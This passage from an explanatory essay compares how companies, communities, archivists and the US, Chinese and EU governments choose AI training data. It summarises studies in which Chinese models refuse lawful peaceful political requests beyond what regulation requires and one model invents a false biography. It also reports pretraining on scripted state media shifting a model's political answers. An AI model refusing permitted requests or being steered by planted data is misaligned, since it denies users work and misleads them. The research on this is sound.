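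The two users can agree on what the answer says, whether it reports Catholic teaching correctly, and how far it departs from each standard. They disagree only about which standard it should meet, so testing the chatbot further would not settle their disagreement. Different wording could help, because "The Catholic Church teaches that remarriage is wrong" is true by either standard, while the second user would have to accept the doctrine to agree that "remarriage is wrong."

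Users who accept Catholic doctrine can still criticize the chatbot, and they have the most reason to complain when it misstates that doctrine. In 2018 Pope Francis revised the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, to call the death penalty inadmissible. Many older documents permit it. A search that mostly fetched those documents would produce an answer that was wrong about current teaching, even though every source was Catholic.

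Someone also has to decide which texts to include. Religion News Service's *Artificial intelligence program poised to shake up Catholic education, doctrine* described the chatbot as limited to official Church documents. By April 2024, according to USCCB's *Catholic chat bot*, it drew on more than 5,700 documents of the magisterium and over 2,300 works of theology and philosophy. Nearly three in ten of the texts were not official teaching, and choosing among theologians takes judgement that the Church's authority doesn't supply. Longbeard has some expert help with this. On Point's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI* introduces the bioethicist Michael Baggot, a priest, as a member of the chatbot's scholarly advisory board.

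Longbeard's founder, Matthew Sanders, says in Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* that the AI "is not the Magisterium" and has no teaching authority. That is the right position, but it means Longbeard must rely mainly on its users' consent to justify its choice of texts. That consent seems fairly sound for adults who download an app named after the Magisterium. National Catholic Reporter also mentions a companion platform for schools and parishes, and consent is less clear for pupils whose Catholic school adopts the product.

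### Communities that keep control

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to the local *iwi*, or tribes. In 2018 it ran a competition in which people read Māori phrases aloud. *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (Hao, *MIT Technology Review*, 2022) reports that about 2,500 people contributed 310 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition for Māori.

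The broadcaster calls itself the guardian of these recordings, not their owner. Its licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, allows access only to organisations that agree to respect Māori values, keep to what the speakers consented to, and pass benefits back to Māori. This arrangement combines two of the grounds, because the speakers agreed to take part and the recordings are of their own language. The broadcaster also had relevant expertise, having worked with native speakers for decades.

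In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published a more general version of the same idea as the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They are meant to accompany the FAIR principles, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all the FAIR principles and still let outsiders profit from a community's language without its permission. Under CARE, the community decides whether to share its data, and a refusal is legitimate even if more data would improve a model.

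An organisation that controls one collection of recordings doesn't control other recordings of the language. OpenAI's 2022 paper on Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on audio from the web, lists 1,381 hours of data labelled as Māori, more than four times what the competition gathered. Te Hiku objected publicly but had no power to prevent this use. As a regional broadcaster, Te Hiku also can't speak for all Māori, and another iwi might prefer to license its recordings to a large company.

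BigScience, a year-long research workshop coordinated by the company Hugging Face, tried to give many communities a say in a single corpus. It produced the language model BLOOM in 2022. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon et al., 2022) describes the model's training data, which is 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. About 62% of the text came from sources that participants had proposed and documented, and the rest came from a filtered web crawl. Fluent speakers helped set the filters for their own languages, which guards against mistakes that a single cut-off for every language would cause.

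The workshop also asked some publishers for permission, including the French newspaper *Le Monde*. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite et al., 2022) went further, proposing an international structure in which local institutions would host texts and keep control of them while a separate body coordinated access. BigScience put only part of this into practice. It could hardly ask everyone whose writing was in the web crawl, which made up more than a third of the corpus, so its right to use that text was much the same as any other developer's.

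### What archivists do

Archivists have long had to choose what to keep, and *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020) recommends several of their practices to people who build datasets. An archive typically has a mission statement that defines what it collects and for whom, and written policies for applying it. A curator who must write "we collect the papers of local trade unions" before seeing any papers has less freedom to leave out embarrassing ones later.

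They also suggest that developers record what they remove from a dataset as well as what they add, have more than one person supervise each decision, and make data collection a full-time career with a code of ethics and a procedure for reviewing violations. This is a better version of the argument from expertise, because the archivist's claim to authority rests partly on knowledge and partly on rules that colleagues and outsiders can hold the archivist to.

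Written policies don't guarantee a fair collection. Archives have mostly preserved the papers of governments, churches and wealthy families, often while following their policies. Nobody can appraise a trillion tokens page by page, so an archivist's methods suit a hospital's document collection or a corpus of a few thousand sources much better than a web crawl. A developer who filters a web crawl can still write down why each filter exists and keep a sample of what it discards.

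### Four questions for any curator

Whatever right a curator claims to choose the texts, outsiders can ask whether the criteria are public, whether anyone can see what was left out, whether decisions can be appealed, and whether users can switch to another model.

| | Are the criteria published? | Can outsiders inspect what was left out? | Can a decision be appealed? | Can users go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
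| Grokipedia | Broad aims, but no definition of neutrality | Partly, by comparison with Wikipedia | By suggesting an edit, which Grok reviews | Yes, if they know where a claim came from |
| Magisterium AI | In outline | Partly, since many Church documents are public | Only to the company | Yes, outside schools that adopt it |
| Te Hiku Media | Yes, in its licence | No, because it restricts access on purpose | To the broadcaster and its iwi | Yes, though some rivals use Māori speech without permission |
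| BigScience | Yes | Partly, through its published filters and documentation | Hardly, since the workshop has ended | Yes |
| Archives run as Jo and Gebru recommend | Yes | Yes, through records of removals | Yes, through professional review | Not for documents that exist only there |

Appeals are Grokipedia's weakest point. Readers can suggest changes for Grok to accept or reject. By early 2026 Grok was also making most of the suggestions itself, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages and found no decisions after late April and 13,002 suggestions waiting. Until then the appeals process had worked, and Grok had accepted about three quarters of factual corrections, often within minutes.

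The record of past decisions was unreliable too. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, the log listed many accepted edits as rejected, even though the articles still included some of those changes. Adair (2026) notes in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that updates resumed in late September. He found 32 errors in the article about his own career, and a second article merged him with a baseball player of the same name. He still credits Grokipedia with adding context that Wikipedia often lacks. On Wikipedia, anyone can read an article's full history and the arguments behind it. The article may still be wrong, but a reader who suspects bias can see who removed a sentence and dispute the removal.

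Users' ability to go elsewhere matters most when a curator relies on their consent. Magisterium AI's users can close the app and ask a general chatbot. Grokipedia's readers can switch to Wikipedia, but Grokipedia's content also reaches people who never chose it. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of AI systems such as ChatGPT. Wikipedia had about 25 million, so Grokipedia's reach is still small. A government that sets rules for every model in its country can remove the alternatives.

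A "no" in the table is sometimes justified. If Te Hiku opened its recordings to every auditor, it would break the promise that persuaded people to contribute. But a speaker of a southern dialect who thinks the software misrecognizes southern speech raises a fair concern, and the training data would help investigate it. Te Hiku could let a trusted auditor count the recordings by dialect without releasing any of them.

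### Those who take part are not typical

The problem with giving more people a say is that participants select themselves. Grokipedia's human contributors are an extreme case. DiResta and Robertson found that 13 people had made 42.6% of all human edit requests, and that more than half of contributors had made only one. Wikipedia has far more editors, but Vlahos and colleagues cite research describing them as predominantly Western, young, white and male.

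Participants also choose where to take part. *How article category in Wikipedia determines the heterogeneity of its editors* found, across several language versions, that articles tied to one country attract a disproportionate share of editors from that country. This helps if Austrians know more about Vienna, but it is more worrying for an article about a war, which each side's editors may describe differently in their own language.

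The choice of languages for the BigScience corpus depended partly on who took part. The organisers began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages, and let any group of at least three fluent participants add another if they agreed to choose its sources. This rule brought in Basque and Catalan but not German, Russian or Japanese, which each have far more speakers. German was left out even though nobody had decided it was unimportant.

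Participation therefore can't make a corpus representative by itself, and a curator who claims that "the community" chose the texts should be able to say how many people that was. Leaving the choice to an owner or a panel of experts wouldn't solve this, because they are even less typical of the people a model affects. The bias of a volunteer group is also easier to correct if the organisers record who took part. They can compare the participants with the population and recruit or pay people from missing groups, as BigScience did to some extent when it sought out speakers of its first eight languages. People with two jobs will rarely volunteer for a data workshop, but they may well object to a finished system that misrepresents their lives, so an appeals process that stays open after release can include some of the people the original process missed.

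## Governments that set standards for training data

Unlike a company choosing texts for its own model, a government can impose one standard on every developer in its market, or on every developer that wants to sell to the state. The United States, China and the European Union all have rules that deal with bias in AI, but the rules target different causes. The American rules are mainly about developers who build their own politics into a model. The Chinese rules focus on measuring harmful text and keeping it out of training data. The European rules target data that doesn't suit a system's purpose, such as hiring-tool data that comes almost entirely from men.

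| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Truthfulness and ideological neutrality | Absence of 31 listed risks, from subversion to discrimination | Data that suits the intended purpose, checked for harmful bias |
| What it covers | Mostly outputs | Training text and outputs | Training, validation and testing data |
| Which systems | Language models that federal agencies buy | Generative AI services for the public | High-risk systems, such as hiring tools |
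| Who checks | The agency, from the vendor's documents | The provider or a hired assessor, then the regulator | Mostly the provider, then national authorities |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Adopted, but not yet binding on high-risk systems |

### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Truth-seeking means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means a model is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity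 and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally put partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them.

Both principles concern outputs and developers' intentions, and neither specifies what a model may learn from. One of the order's examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order attributes this to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. If that is right, the bias came from a developer's attempt to correct the model, and choosing better web pages would not have prevented it.

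The two principles may also conflict. A vendor that trained a model to be truthful might accidentally make it lean left, as happened with most of Fulay and colleagues' reward models. The order bans developers only from encoding judgements intentionally, so this vendor might not breach that ban, but an agency could still complain that the model isn't neutral.

The order defines a large language model as one trained on "vast, diverse datasets", so a vendor could argue that a model trained only on a small curated corpus falls outside the rules. Agencies can choose to apply the rules to other kinds of AI, which would close most of this gap.

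One defence of the order is that the government, like any customer, may specify what it wants to buy. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and vendors may still sell a different model to everyone else.

The main criticism is that the order's definition of neutrality is partisan. DEI is the only ideology it names, and it counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make a model ideological. Yet Schwartz and colleagues, writing for the government's own standards institute in 2022, listed systemic bias as one of the three main sources of bias in AI. A model that explained how an institution's rules can disadvantage a group might therefore breach the order by repeating what a federal institute had published.

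### What agencies ask vendors for

In December 2025, the White House's budget office turned the principles into contract terms with a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Office of Management and Budget, 2025). The memo's version of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI", which makes the wording more even-handed, but the order remains in effect.

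Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way for users to report outputs that breach the principles, and a summary of the model, the system or the data. According to the memo, vendors rarely produce all three kinds of summary. A vendor could therefore meet the minimum without describing its training text in any detail.

An agency that wants more information can ask what the vendor did in training to make answers factual, which instructions and filters shape them, and whether any training took place outside the United States. It can also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The memo's example of such a test uses pairs of prompts on political topics and resembles the one Anthropic had recently published. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor pays for removing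 the model.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter that put the memo into effect across the department and added both principles to all new solicitations and orders for language models. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies must amend only where practicable. The memo also doesn't require agencies to publish what vendors give them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the terms have changed any model.

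The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, calls the guidance relatively limited because it doesn't prohibit any particular model. But the firm points out that the federal government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, so its terms can affect how companies build products for everyone. This weakens the defence that the government is only setting terms for its own purchases.

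### China's limits on training text

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register with the regulator before launch. In February 2024 a national standards committee published TC260-003, which contains numerical tests to support these rules. It is available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024).

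A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, built on that document and took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, as did universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

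Before collecting text from a source, such as a website or a dataset, the provider must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use the source. The provider repeats the check after collection, with the same limit, and then filters everything that remains. People then read at least 4,000 random items from the filtered data, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. Software also checks at least 10% of the data, of which at least 98% must be acceptable.

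A sample of 4,000 makes the test quite precise. The corpus passes if readers find no more than 160 unacceptable items. If 5% of the whole corpus were unacceptable, they would expect to find 200, and the corpus would pass by chance only about once in 500 attempts. If the true share were 3%, it would almost always pass. These figures assume that the readers agree about what is unacceptable, which is much less certain.

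For training data, "illegal and unhealthy" mainly means content that involves any of 29 listed risks. Eight are violations of socialist core values, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining national unity, promoting violence or pornography, and spreading "false and harmful information". Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health. The other twelve are commercial violations, such as infringing copyright, and violations of individuals' rights, such as privacy. Two more risks, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to services in sensitive fields such as medicine.

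The standard also covers outputs. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The model is also tested on two question banks, one of questions it should refuse and one of questions it should answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second. The second bank has to include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss China at all. But the provider builds both banks and could fill the second with easy questions.

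The 2025 standard omits two rules from TC260-003. One banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, and the other required services built on another company's model to use a registered model. Developers may now have a little more freedom in choosing sources, although much of what China blocks would presumably still count as harmful under the standard's list.

Under TC260-003, a provider could do the assessment itself or hire someone else to, and a self-assessment needed the signatures of the people responsible. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also conducts its own audits. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered with it, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. CSET doubts that the regulator can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese companies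 compete fiercely and release models quickly.

Parts of the standard are defensible. Its criteria are public and numerical, unlike those of most private curators, and it covers discrimination and consent to the use of personal data. Sampling a source before using it is good practice whatever the curator is looking for.

The main objection is to the political part of the list. "Harming the national image" could cover an accurate report of a famine or a corrupt official. CSET similarly notes that a draft companion standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, treats criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety problem. The source limit can also remove a lot of unobjectionable text. If 6% of the articles in a 100,000-article news archive contain listed content, the provider loses the other 94,000 too.

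### How Chinese models answer political questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, up to 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time.

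One Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models tested. But two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were within the American range, at about 8%.

Pan and Xu considered whether the training text alone could explain the refusals. Chinese-language text already lacks much of what the government has censored, so a model trained on it should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. The models did, but refusal rates differed much less between languages than between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive topics, the Chinese and American models' refusal rates were also much closer. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, dates from before the 2023 rules took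 effect.

This makes regulation a likely cause, but it doesn't rule out the training data. A developer that filtered its English text as strictly as its Chinese text would produce a model that refused in both languages. A model trained on no text about Liu Xiaobo seems more likely to invent an answer than to refuse, so the refusals probably come from later training or from a filter on the service. The invented answers are easier to explain by gaps in the training data. Pan and Xu state that their study can't establish that regulation caused the behaviour, and most of their models date from 2023.

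In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5. In their first comparison, the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. However, 17 of the 70 possible ways of dividing the eight models into two groups gave a difference at least that large, and the difference vanished when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

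Their second experiment is more convincing because it compares each model with itself. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the cities and the name of the government. One version might mention Beijing and Shanghai, another Washington and Atlanta, and a third two invented towns. Chinese models refused the version about China substantially more often. General caution about politics can't explain this, since it would affect all three versions equally.

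The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government. The standard's list doesn't ban peaceful pro-government rallies, so the models seem to restrict more than the standard requires. Liu and colleagues can't tell whether this behaviour comes from pretraining text, later training or safety policies.

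### State media in everyone's training data

A government can also influence models it doesn't regulate, by influencing what is on the web. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset drawn from Common Crawl, for text that matched articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3% to 24%.

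Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites copy the material. A developer who excluded state media by web address would miss most of it. A developer following the Chinese standard would have no reason to remove it, and could easily increase its share. For example, if 24% of the documents about a leader contain scripted text, and a filter discards half of the others for harming the national image, the scripted share rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.38), or about 39%.

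To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2, an American model, on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democratic country.

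This is the best evidence here that training text, rather than regulation or a later filter, can cause a political lean, although the method only approximates how companies train their models. For commercial models, Waight and colleagues could only compare answers across languages. When GPT-3.5 was asked about China, research assistants judged its answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On unrelated subjects, they chose the Chinese version about half the time, as expected by chance.

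The pattern extends beyond China. Among 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, those with less press freedom tended to be described more favourably by commercial models in that language than in English, though this is only a correlation. A rerun published on solomonmg, the website of the study's co-author Solomon Messing, found that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than older ones, so the problem may not have faded.

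Together, these studies show that government-controlled text can influence a model, and that Chinese models treat politics in China as a special case. None of them compares two versions of a model that differ only in whether the developer applied the Chinese standard to the training text. A favourable answer from a Chinese model could therefore come from the standard, from state media that the developer never thought to exclude, or from later training.

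### Article 10 of the European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its main data rules in Article 10, which applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people for loans or decide who gets public benefits. A system intended to influence how people vote would also be high-risk, but a general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it answers political questions.

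Providers must examine their data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the system's intended purpose. Providers must consider the place and setting where people will use the system, so a hospital tool trained only on patients in Stockholm might not be suitable for Naples.

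The best feature of this approach is that it ties the standard to a purpose, because the same dataset can suit one task and be biased for another. Article 10 also requires a provider to examine its text whether it is curated or taken from the web, with no presumption that curated text is better.

But representative data can still be biased. More representative cost records would not have fixed the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because cost was the wrong thing to predict. A provider examining its data for bias, as Article 10 requires, could find this problem, but only by comparing the scores with patients' health. The article also doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use when measures conflict, such as equal error rates and equally reliable scores.

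Checking for bias often requires sensitive information, such as people's ethnicity or health, whose use EU data protection law restricts. The AI Act therefore lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, adds an Article 4a that extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main conditions for providers of high-risk systems. These providers may use sensitive data only when it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would be inadequate. They must also secure the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

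Mondaq reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities listed the use of sensitive data among their key concerns about the proposal. The final deal restored the test of strict necessity, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Using such data involves a trade-off, because the people whom bias harms most may also have the most to lose if records of their ethnicity or health leak.

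The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It kept the duty to examine data for bias but delayed it. Most high-risk systems were due to comply from August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines are now in 2027 and 2028. A new permission in Article 4a already lets providers collect sensitive data to look for bias, so that they can prepare before Article 10 requires them to check for it.

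One reason for the delay is that the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. The Parliament and Council acknowledge this in the Omnibus, along with delays in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance. Without the standards, providers have no agreed test of what "sufficiently representative" means. By contrast, China's standard sets exact percentages, but some of the categories they apply to are very vague.

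### One question under three sets of rules

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Taiwan is part of China. The chatbot answers that Taiwan governs itself and elects its own leaders, that Beijing claims it as Chinese territory, and that most countries have no formal diplomatic relations with it. This answer fits both American principles because it is accurate and doesn't take a side on what Taiwan's status should be, but a Chinese assessor could count it as "undermining national unity".

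If the chatbot answers only that Taiwan has always been an inalienable part of China, the answer would probably pass the Chinese test. It would not be acceptable under the American rules, because it presents one side of a political dispute as fact and leaves out that Taiwan governs itself. It would be acceptable under those rules if the user had asked for Beijing's official position, because the neutrality principle allows judgements that a user prompts.

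Article 10 doesn't apply to either answer, since an ordinary chatbot isn't a high-risk system. But if a company built a hiring tool on the same model and the tool ranked applicants of Taiwanese origin lower, Article 10 would require the provider to look for the cause in its data, regardless of what the model wrote about Taiwan's status.

One answer would rarely disqualify a model. The Chinese standard allows up to 10% of sampled answers to fail, and an American vendor gets time to correct a breach before it loses a contract. But a developer that wants to sell in both countries can't satisfy both sets of rules with the same answer. It could offer a separate version in each country, which is fairly easy if the restriction is a filter on the service. If the restriction is in the model's weights, it applies wherever the model is used, including in products that other companies build on an open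 model. The American memo partly addresses this problem by allowing agencies to ask vendors to disclose any change they made to comply with another government's rules. The wording is broad enough to include the EU and individual American states as well as China.
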